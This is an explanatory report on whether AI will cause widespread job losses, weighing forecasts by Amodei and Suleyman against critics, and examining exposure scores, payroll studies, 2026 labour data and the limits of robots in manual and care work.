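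Foreign competition matters most for goods. Suppose a country reserves factory work for people, so that a toaster costs $12 to make, while an automated factory abroad makes one for $8. Shops will import the toasters, and the protected workers will lose their jobs. A 50 per cent tariff would keep the foreign toasters out, but shoppers would pay more and the country would still struggle to sell its toasters abroad. Care doesn't have this problem, because an elderly parent has to be bathed where they live. Japan, where there are too few young carers, could let robots do the work without threatening carers' jobs in America. Permanent protection for personal services is therefore much more practical than the temporary protection Gates suggests for factory workers.

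### What Gates wants from Congress

Gates asked for some of this in his December letter. Besides job tracking, retraining and tax rules that favour employment, he wants lawmakers to identify work that "should be reserved for humans", Marsano reported. Congress could favour employment by cutting payroll taxes on low wages rather than taxing robots. That would be closer to what Acemoglu and colleagues recommend, but Congress would need to find the money elsewhere.

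Gates argues that only the federal government can act on the necessary scale. He cites the public jobs of the Great Depression, the G.I. Bill's funding of veterans' education after the Second World War, and the trillions of dollars spent during COVID. These examples show that Washington can spend enormous sums quickly, but the veterans graduated into an economy that needed them, and Gates expects today's displaced workers to find far fewer openings. Casar compared relying on job training during mass unemployment to "offering swimming lessons on the Titanic".

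Better tracking is the most modest request and probably the easiest to justify, because it costs little and Congress would need the figures to decide when to raise a tax like Casar's or which workers to protect.

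## Are most other jobs at risk?

Most other jobs don't appear to be at risk in the next few years. American unemployment was low in late 2026, and even the occupations most exposed to AI had more workers than before ChatGPT's release. Young people looking for office work are the main exception. The longer-term risk is much harder to judge, partly because it depends on robots as well as software.

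### The case for mass job losses

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, told Axios in May 2025 that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years and push unemployment to between 10 and 20 per cent. The United States has about 170.5 million people in its labour force, 6.9 million of them unemployed. About 10 million more people would be out of work if unemployment reached 10 per cent, and about 27 million more if it reached 20 per cent. Jim Farley, who runs Ford, went further that summer and said AI would replace half of all American white-collar workers.

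Amodei gave his reasons in a January 2026 essay, "The Adolescence of Technology". Like Gates, he thinks AI differs from earlier machines because it can also do the work that displaced people would normally move into. A junior lawyer can't easily move to finance or consulting if the same model does the junior work there too. AI companies also look for tasks their models do badly and try to improve the next version at them, so people may not keep those tasks for long.

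AI's progress since then has strengthened this argument, but the argument is mostly about what AI can do and less about how quickly employers will reorganise around it. Amodei's five-year forecast runs until May 2030, so it hasn't failed, but after eighteen months unemployment was far below 10 per cent.

In February 2026, Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft gave the Financial Times a much shorter deadline. He said of office work that "most of those tasks will be fully automated by an AI" within 12 to 18 months, which means by August 2027 at the latest. Headlines reported this as a claim about jobs, and he was right to object. But he later explained that AI would help with dull and repetitive work, which is a weaker claim than "fully automated", so he softened his own forecast as well as correcting the headlines.

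### The case against

Anil Gupta, a professor of strategy at the University of Maryland, replied to Gates's August essay within a week. In *Smith’s Anil Gupta Pushes Back on Bill Gates’ AI Job‑Loss Warnings* (Robert H. Smith School of Business, 2026), he accepts that large job losses may come but sees no evidence of them so far. American employers posted 4.2 million new jobs in the last quarter of 2025, compared with 4.0 million in the same quarter of 2019. Postings aimed explicitly at recent graduates made up 12.6 per cent of the total, up from 11.7 per cent when OpenAI launched ChatGPT and 8.7 per cent in early 2018. Gupta thinks young people have an advantage because they are cheaper to hire and learned to use AI at college.

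His figures are hard to reconcile with a general collapse in hiring. They are weaker evidence about beginners in office jobs, because the 12.6 per cent covers every occupation. If hospitals advertise for more new nurses while banks stop advertising for new analysts, the overall share can still rise. Advertisements also don't always lead to hires, and AI makes it easier for employers to advertise jobs they have little intention of filling.

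Peter Cappelli, an economist at the Wharton business school, argued in Fortune (2026) that savings on tasks rarely add up to whole jobs. If AI takes over the reports that fill 20 per cent of a school principal's time, the school still needs a principal. But an insurer with 100 claims clerks who each save 20 per cent of their time could manage with 80. Cappelli's argument therefore applies much better to people who work alone in their role than to people in large teams.

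Fortune reported that Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, compares work to a sandwich whose bun is growing while the meat shrinks. The bun presumably stands for deciding what to do and checking the result.

If large job losses do come, Gupta would shorten the working week. Five people who each work five days do 25 days' work in total. If AI takes over five of those days, they can each work four, and nobody has to lose their job. But AI won't take over the same share of everyone's work. It might take over 60 per cent of a translator's work and none of a roofer's, and a four-day week for roofers would mean fewer roofs without helping the translators.

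### What an exposure score measures

Newspapers often support predictions of mass job losses with rankings of occupations by their exposure to AI. The best known comes from *Working with AI* (Tomlinson, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025), a study by Microsoft researchers of about 200,000 anonymised conversations that Americans had with the company's Copilot chatbot between January and September 2024.

An AI model matched each conversation to a standard list of 332 work activities, such as responding to customers' questions. The researchers counted an activity only if it made up at least 0.05 per cent of Copilot use. They then estimated how often Copilot completed the task (completion) and how often it could handle at least a moderate part of the activity (scope). Each activity also has a weight for its importance to the occupation:

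Score = sum of (weight × completion × scope) over the activities that count

Suppose a travel agent's job is 50 per cent answering customers' questions, 30 per cent making bookings and 20 per cent inspecting hotels. If completion is 90 per cent and scope is 50 per cent for answering questions, that task adds 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.5, or 0.225, to the travel agent's score. If completion is 80 per cent and scope is 40 per cent for making bookings, that adds 0.3 × 0.8 × 0.4, or 0.096. Inspecting hotels adds nothing because hardly anyone asks a chatbot to do it, so the total score is about 0.32.

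The formula doesn't include wages, prices or customers, so it can't be used to determine whether the agency should dismiss anyone. The 98 per cent that reporters quoted for interpreters and translators was the share of their work activities that people used Copilot for often enough to count. Their actual score in the original release was 0.49.

That release listed the 40 highest-scoring occupations, which Windows Central reported under the title *AI threatens to eliminate 40 job roles* (2025). The researchers rejected that reading in Microsoft's *Applicability vs. job displacement*. Gizmodo made the opposite mistake by presenting the lowest-scoring occupations as an answer to which jobs are safe. The study covers only language models, and Fortune reported the researchers' warning that other kinds of AI could affect truck drivers.

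The revised study gives average scores for groups of occupations, including several that the reported list leaves out:

| Group | Score | On the reported list? |
|---|---|---|
| Computer occupations | 0.29 | Programmers |
| Engineers | 0.22 | Some energy experts |
| Life scientists | 0.20 | Biologists |
| Entertainers, athletes and related workers | 0.16 | Athletes |
| Doctors, nurses and similar | 0.13 | No |
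| Cleaners and pest controllers | 0.08 | No |
| Construction trades, including electricians | 0.07 | No |
| Home health aides and nursing assistants | 0.04 | No |

A chatbot is more useful to programmers and biologists than to cleaners, electricians or carers. If low exposure to AI made a job safe, the reported list would have left out some of the safest jobs and included some of the least safe.

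In August 2026 the US Bureau of Labor Statistics published *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories*, which combines five studies, including Microsoft's, and sorts 831 occupations into four groups, from low to very high exposure. The bureau first converted every score into a rank, so some occupations would come out at the top even if AI were barely useful to anyone. The bureau warns that even low exposure doesn't necessarily mean a job is safe.

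Researchers don't agree on the rankings either. *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026) compares seven sets of exposure predictions and finds that they differ markedly because researchers used different assumptions and methods. Data on how people use Claude, for instance, suggest high exposure for teaching, coaching and advising. A school-leaver's decision about whether to teach could therefore depend on which ranking they read.

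### Young workers in exposed occupations

Payroll records are much better evidence, because they show how many people employers pay. *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) is the best-known study of them. Its three Stanford researchers published it in August 2025 and updated it a year later, using records from ADP, a company that runs payrolls for other firms. They followed the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026, covering between 3.5 and 5 million full-time workers each month, and sorted occupations into five groups by exposure to AI.

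The researchers found no sign of widespread job losses. Employment across all these firms grew by about 6 per cent between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026. In the most exposed fifth of occupations it still grew by about 4 per cent.

Workers aged 22 to 25 have done worse. Since 2022, their employment has fallen by about 11 per cent in the two most exposed groups and grown by about 10 per cent in the other three. Their employment in the exposed groups is therefore about 19 per cent lower than if it had kept pace with the others. Older workers show no comparable gap.

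The gap has grown considerably in a year, from 15 per cent in July 2025 to 19 per cent. The first version of the study reported a decline of 13 per cent, but the researchers have since changed their main measure, so that figure isn't comparable with the 19 per cent.

Firms reduced the number of young people they employed mostly by hiring fewer, and did not dismiss more of them. Base pay hardly changed. The losses were concentrated in occupations where people tend to have AI do tasks for them. Employment was flat or rising in occupations where they tend to use it as an assistant. This difference is probably the best reason to suspect that AI caused the losses, because a general slump in office hiring probably wouldn't produce it.

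Young workers' employment growth was about 18 percentage points lower in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI than in the least exposed fifth. The best reason to doubt that AI caused this gap is that it halves, to 9 points, after adjusting for each occupation's share of college graduates. Adjusting for sensitivity to interest rates leaves it unchanged. In a larger sample of firms, the adjustment for graduates reduces the gap from 19 points to 6, which is too small to distinguish from zero. Graduates may be having trouble for reasons unrelated to AI, or AI may be the reason, since it learned from the same kind of written material that colleges teach. Adjusting for education can't separate these explanations.

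The timing is also in dispute. *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues, 2026) argues that these jobs were already in decline before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Brynjolfsson and colleagues accept that exposed and unexposed jobs were already diverging, especially during the pandemic, but reply that the gap had closed by the time of the release, so the later decline isn't just a return to normal.

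*Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Meng and Chen, 2026) looks for the same pattern in public data. In government employment records, young workers' employment in exposed industries fell by about 16 per cent relative to older workers and other industries. But the same calculation gives declines of about 15 per cent around the 2001 recession and 18 per cent around the 2008–09 recession, both before generative AI was available. In a separate household survey, the decline is about 12 per cent, but it shrinks to 2 per cent when every combination of occupation and state counts equally.

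The comparison shows that beginners in these jobs are vulnerable to any slump. It doesn't rule out AI as a cause, because the United States has had no recession since 2020. Older workers in exposed industries also lost jobs in the two earlier episodes, but they apparently haven't this time.

Studies of firms that adopt AI disagree about its effect on hiring, even though they should be more decisive. Lichtinger and Hosseini Maasoum found that American firms that adopted AI cut their hiring of beginners by 22 per cent from 2023, according to *A theory-based AI automation exposure index* (2025). Humlum and Vestergaard found no such effect in Denmark, where they could also observe individual workplaces.

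AI has probably made it harder for young Americans to start an office career, but nobody knows how much of the 19 per cent it explains. Even if it explains all of it, the missing jobs come to only roughly 1 per cent of total employment in the sample, because workers aged 22 to 25 are less than a tenth of the sample and a little over half of them were in the more exposed occupations. Gupta may also be right about graduate job postings, since young people's employment has grown in the less exposed occupations.

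### The job market in late 2026

The American unemployment rate was 4.0 per cent in November 2026, down from 4.5 per cent a year earlier, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026). Among graduates aged 25 and over, the group with the most office workers, the rate fell from 2.9 to 2.4 per cent.

These figures make the job market look better than it is. The number of people in work fell slightly over the year, from 163.8 to 163.6 million. Rainey (2026) explained in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* that unemployment fell because about a million people left the labour force. Employers cut 6,000 jobs in November, after adding an average of 67,000 a month over the previous year, 30,000 of them in healthcare. Prices also rose faster than wages.

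Retirement and lower immigration are more likely than AI to explain most of the decline in the labour force. If AI were pushing people out, the number who had stopped looking for work because they thought there were no jobs should be high. In November it was only 328,000, and falling.

Employers announced 692,510 layoffs in the first eleven months of 2026, down 41 per cent from the year before, according to the monthly count by the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas (Blumenfeld, *Challenger Report*, 2026). But they named AI as a reason for 142,393 of these cuts, more than two and a half times as many as in the same months of 2025 (Human Resources Director, *AI job cuts near 21,000, the highest monthly total since May*, 2026).

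The AI figure jumped from 1,265 in October to 20,992 in November. Procter & Gamble may account for much of the rise. The Ohio-based company said in November that it would cut its product-supply workforce by 20 to 30 per cent by 2030, and named AI among the reasons. Announced cuts in Ohio rose from fewer than 1,400 in November 2025 to almost 16,000 a year later. Insurers also announced more cuts than in any previous month on record, so the layoffs are no longer confined to technology companies.

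Nobody checks the reasons employers give for layoffs, and a chief executive may prefer to blame AI rather than admit that sales are falling. Even if all the stated reasons are true, the year's AI layoffs amount to fewer than one American job in 1,000. Layoff counts would also exclude most of what the payroll study found, because a company that stops hiring graduates has no layoffs to announce.

### Work that depends on hands or care

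Electricians, nurses and cleaners are missing from the reported list, although official forecasts for much of this work are good. In *Employment Projections* (2026), the Bureau of Labor Statistics expects total employment to grow by 3.5 per cent between 2025 and 2035. It expects growth of 13.3 per cent in healthcare support and 41 per cent for nurse practitioners, who are nurses with extra training who can diagnose patients and prescribe drugs. It also expects 847,300 more home health and personal care aides, according to Axios' *The top-growing jobs in the country* (2026). That is about one in seven of all the new jobs. ACTE, an association for vocational education, reported that the previous projections, for 2024 to 2034, included 77,400 new jobs for electricians.

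Office and administrative work is forecast to lose the most jobs, 752,100 in ten years, partly because of AI. That is only 4 per cent, far less than Amodei expects. Computer and mathematical occupations, which have some of the highest exposure scores, are forecast to grow by 7.3 per cent.

The bureau usually changes its forecasts for a new technology only when there is convincing evidence of a lasting effect. This caution will prevent many false alarms if AI spreads gradually, but it means the projections will miss a sudden spread. The projections are therefore better evidence about ageing, which is driving demand for carers, than about AI.

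Job growth doesn't always produce good jobs. The median registered nurse earned about $93,600 in 2024, more than two and a half times as much as a home care aide. The forecast growth in aide jobs alone would more than offset all the lost office jobs, but many clerks who switched would take a pay cut, and some would be bad at the work.

Physical work has been much harder to automate than office work. The roboticist Hans Moravec noticed in the 1980s that computers could match adults at board games but could not match toddlers at seeing and moving, a contrast now known as Moravec's paradox. Part of the reason is a lack of training data. Language models learned from a vast amount of text that people had already written, but nobody had made a comparable record of what hands feel during tasks such as folding a towel.

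Robots have become better at physical work. Humanoid robots from the company Figure loaded more than 90,000 metal parts at a BMW factory in South Carolina, in a project that lasted about eleven months and ended in 2025. But they repeated one job in a place that engineers had prepared for them, whereas a hotel cleaner faces a different mess in every room. When the company 1X began taking orders for a $20,000 household robot in October 2025, it planned for a human operator to guide the machine remotely through chores it hadn't learned.

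Care is harder still, because the robot has to handle a frail person who may be frightened. The researcher James Wright watched a Japanese care home try out a robot that lifts residents. Staff stopped using it after a few days because wheeling it between rooms took too long. Nurses are also protected because they need a licence and a mistake can kill somebody. Cleaners usually have neither protection, and most customers don't mind whether a person does the work. Of the three jobs, cleaning therefore looks the least secure once robots are good enough.

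### What would settle the disagreement?

Both sides agree that AI will do many more tasks. They disagree about how fast employers will adopt it, whether people will find new tasks, and whether robots will soon automate physical work too.

Meng and Chen call for data that link a company's use of AI to its later decisions about hiring, dismissing and replacing staff. If companies that adopted AI stopped filling vacancies while similar companies kept filling them, interest rates would be an unlikely explanation. In the meantime, the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries dashboard* tracks the payroll patterns. Amodei's forecast implies that the gap should spread to older workers as AI takes on harder tasks. For workers aged 26 to 30, it is currently only 5 to 7 percentage points, depending on the sample. A rise to 15 points by 2028 would suggest that Amodei is much closer to right than Gupta,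 while no change despite far greater use of AI by companies would suggest that he is wrong.

New tasks are harder to count, because official lists of occupations take years to include them. Payroll records could show sooner how many people have job titles that didn't exist in 2022, and whether beginners can get those jobs. Counting new titles wouldn't be enough, since AI might take over the new tasks almost as soon as people invent them. The share of national income that goes to workers would also be useful. If it fell steadily for several years while the economy grew, new tasks probably wouldn't be replacing the ones lost to AI fast enough.

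The most useful figures for robots are the cost of an hour's work and how often a person has to step in. Suppose a $20,000 robot works 2,000 hours a year for three years, which comes to $3.33 an hour. It takes three hours to do what a cleaner does in one, and a remote operator who earns $20 an hour guides it a quarter of the time, which adds $5 an hour. An hour's worth of cleaning then costs 3 × ($3.33 + $5), or $25, compared with $18 for a cleaner. If the robot needs help only 5 per cent of the time, the cost falls to $13 at the same speed and price.

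Companies that make robots have these figures but seldom publish them. The figures matter to office workers too, because if robots become cheaper than a cleaner or an electrician's assistant by 2030, many people who lose office jobs will be retraining for manual jobs that are also about to disappear.
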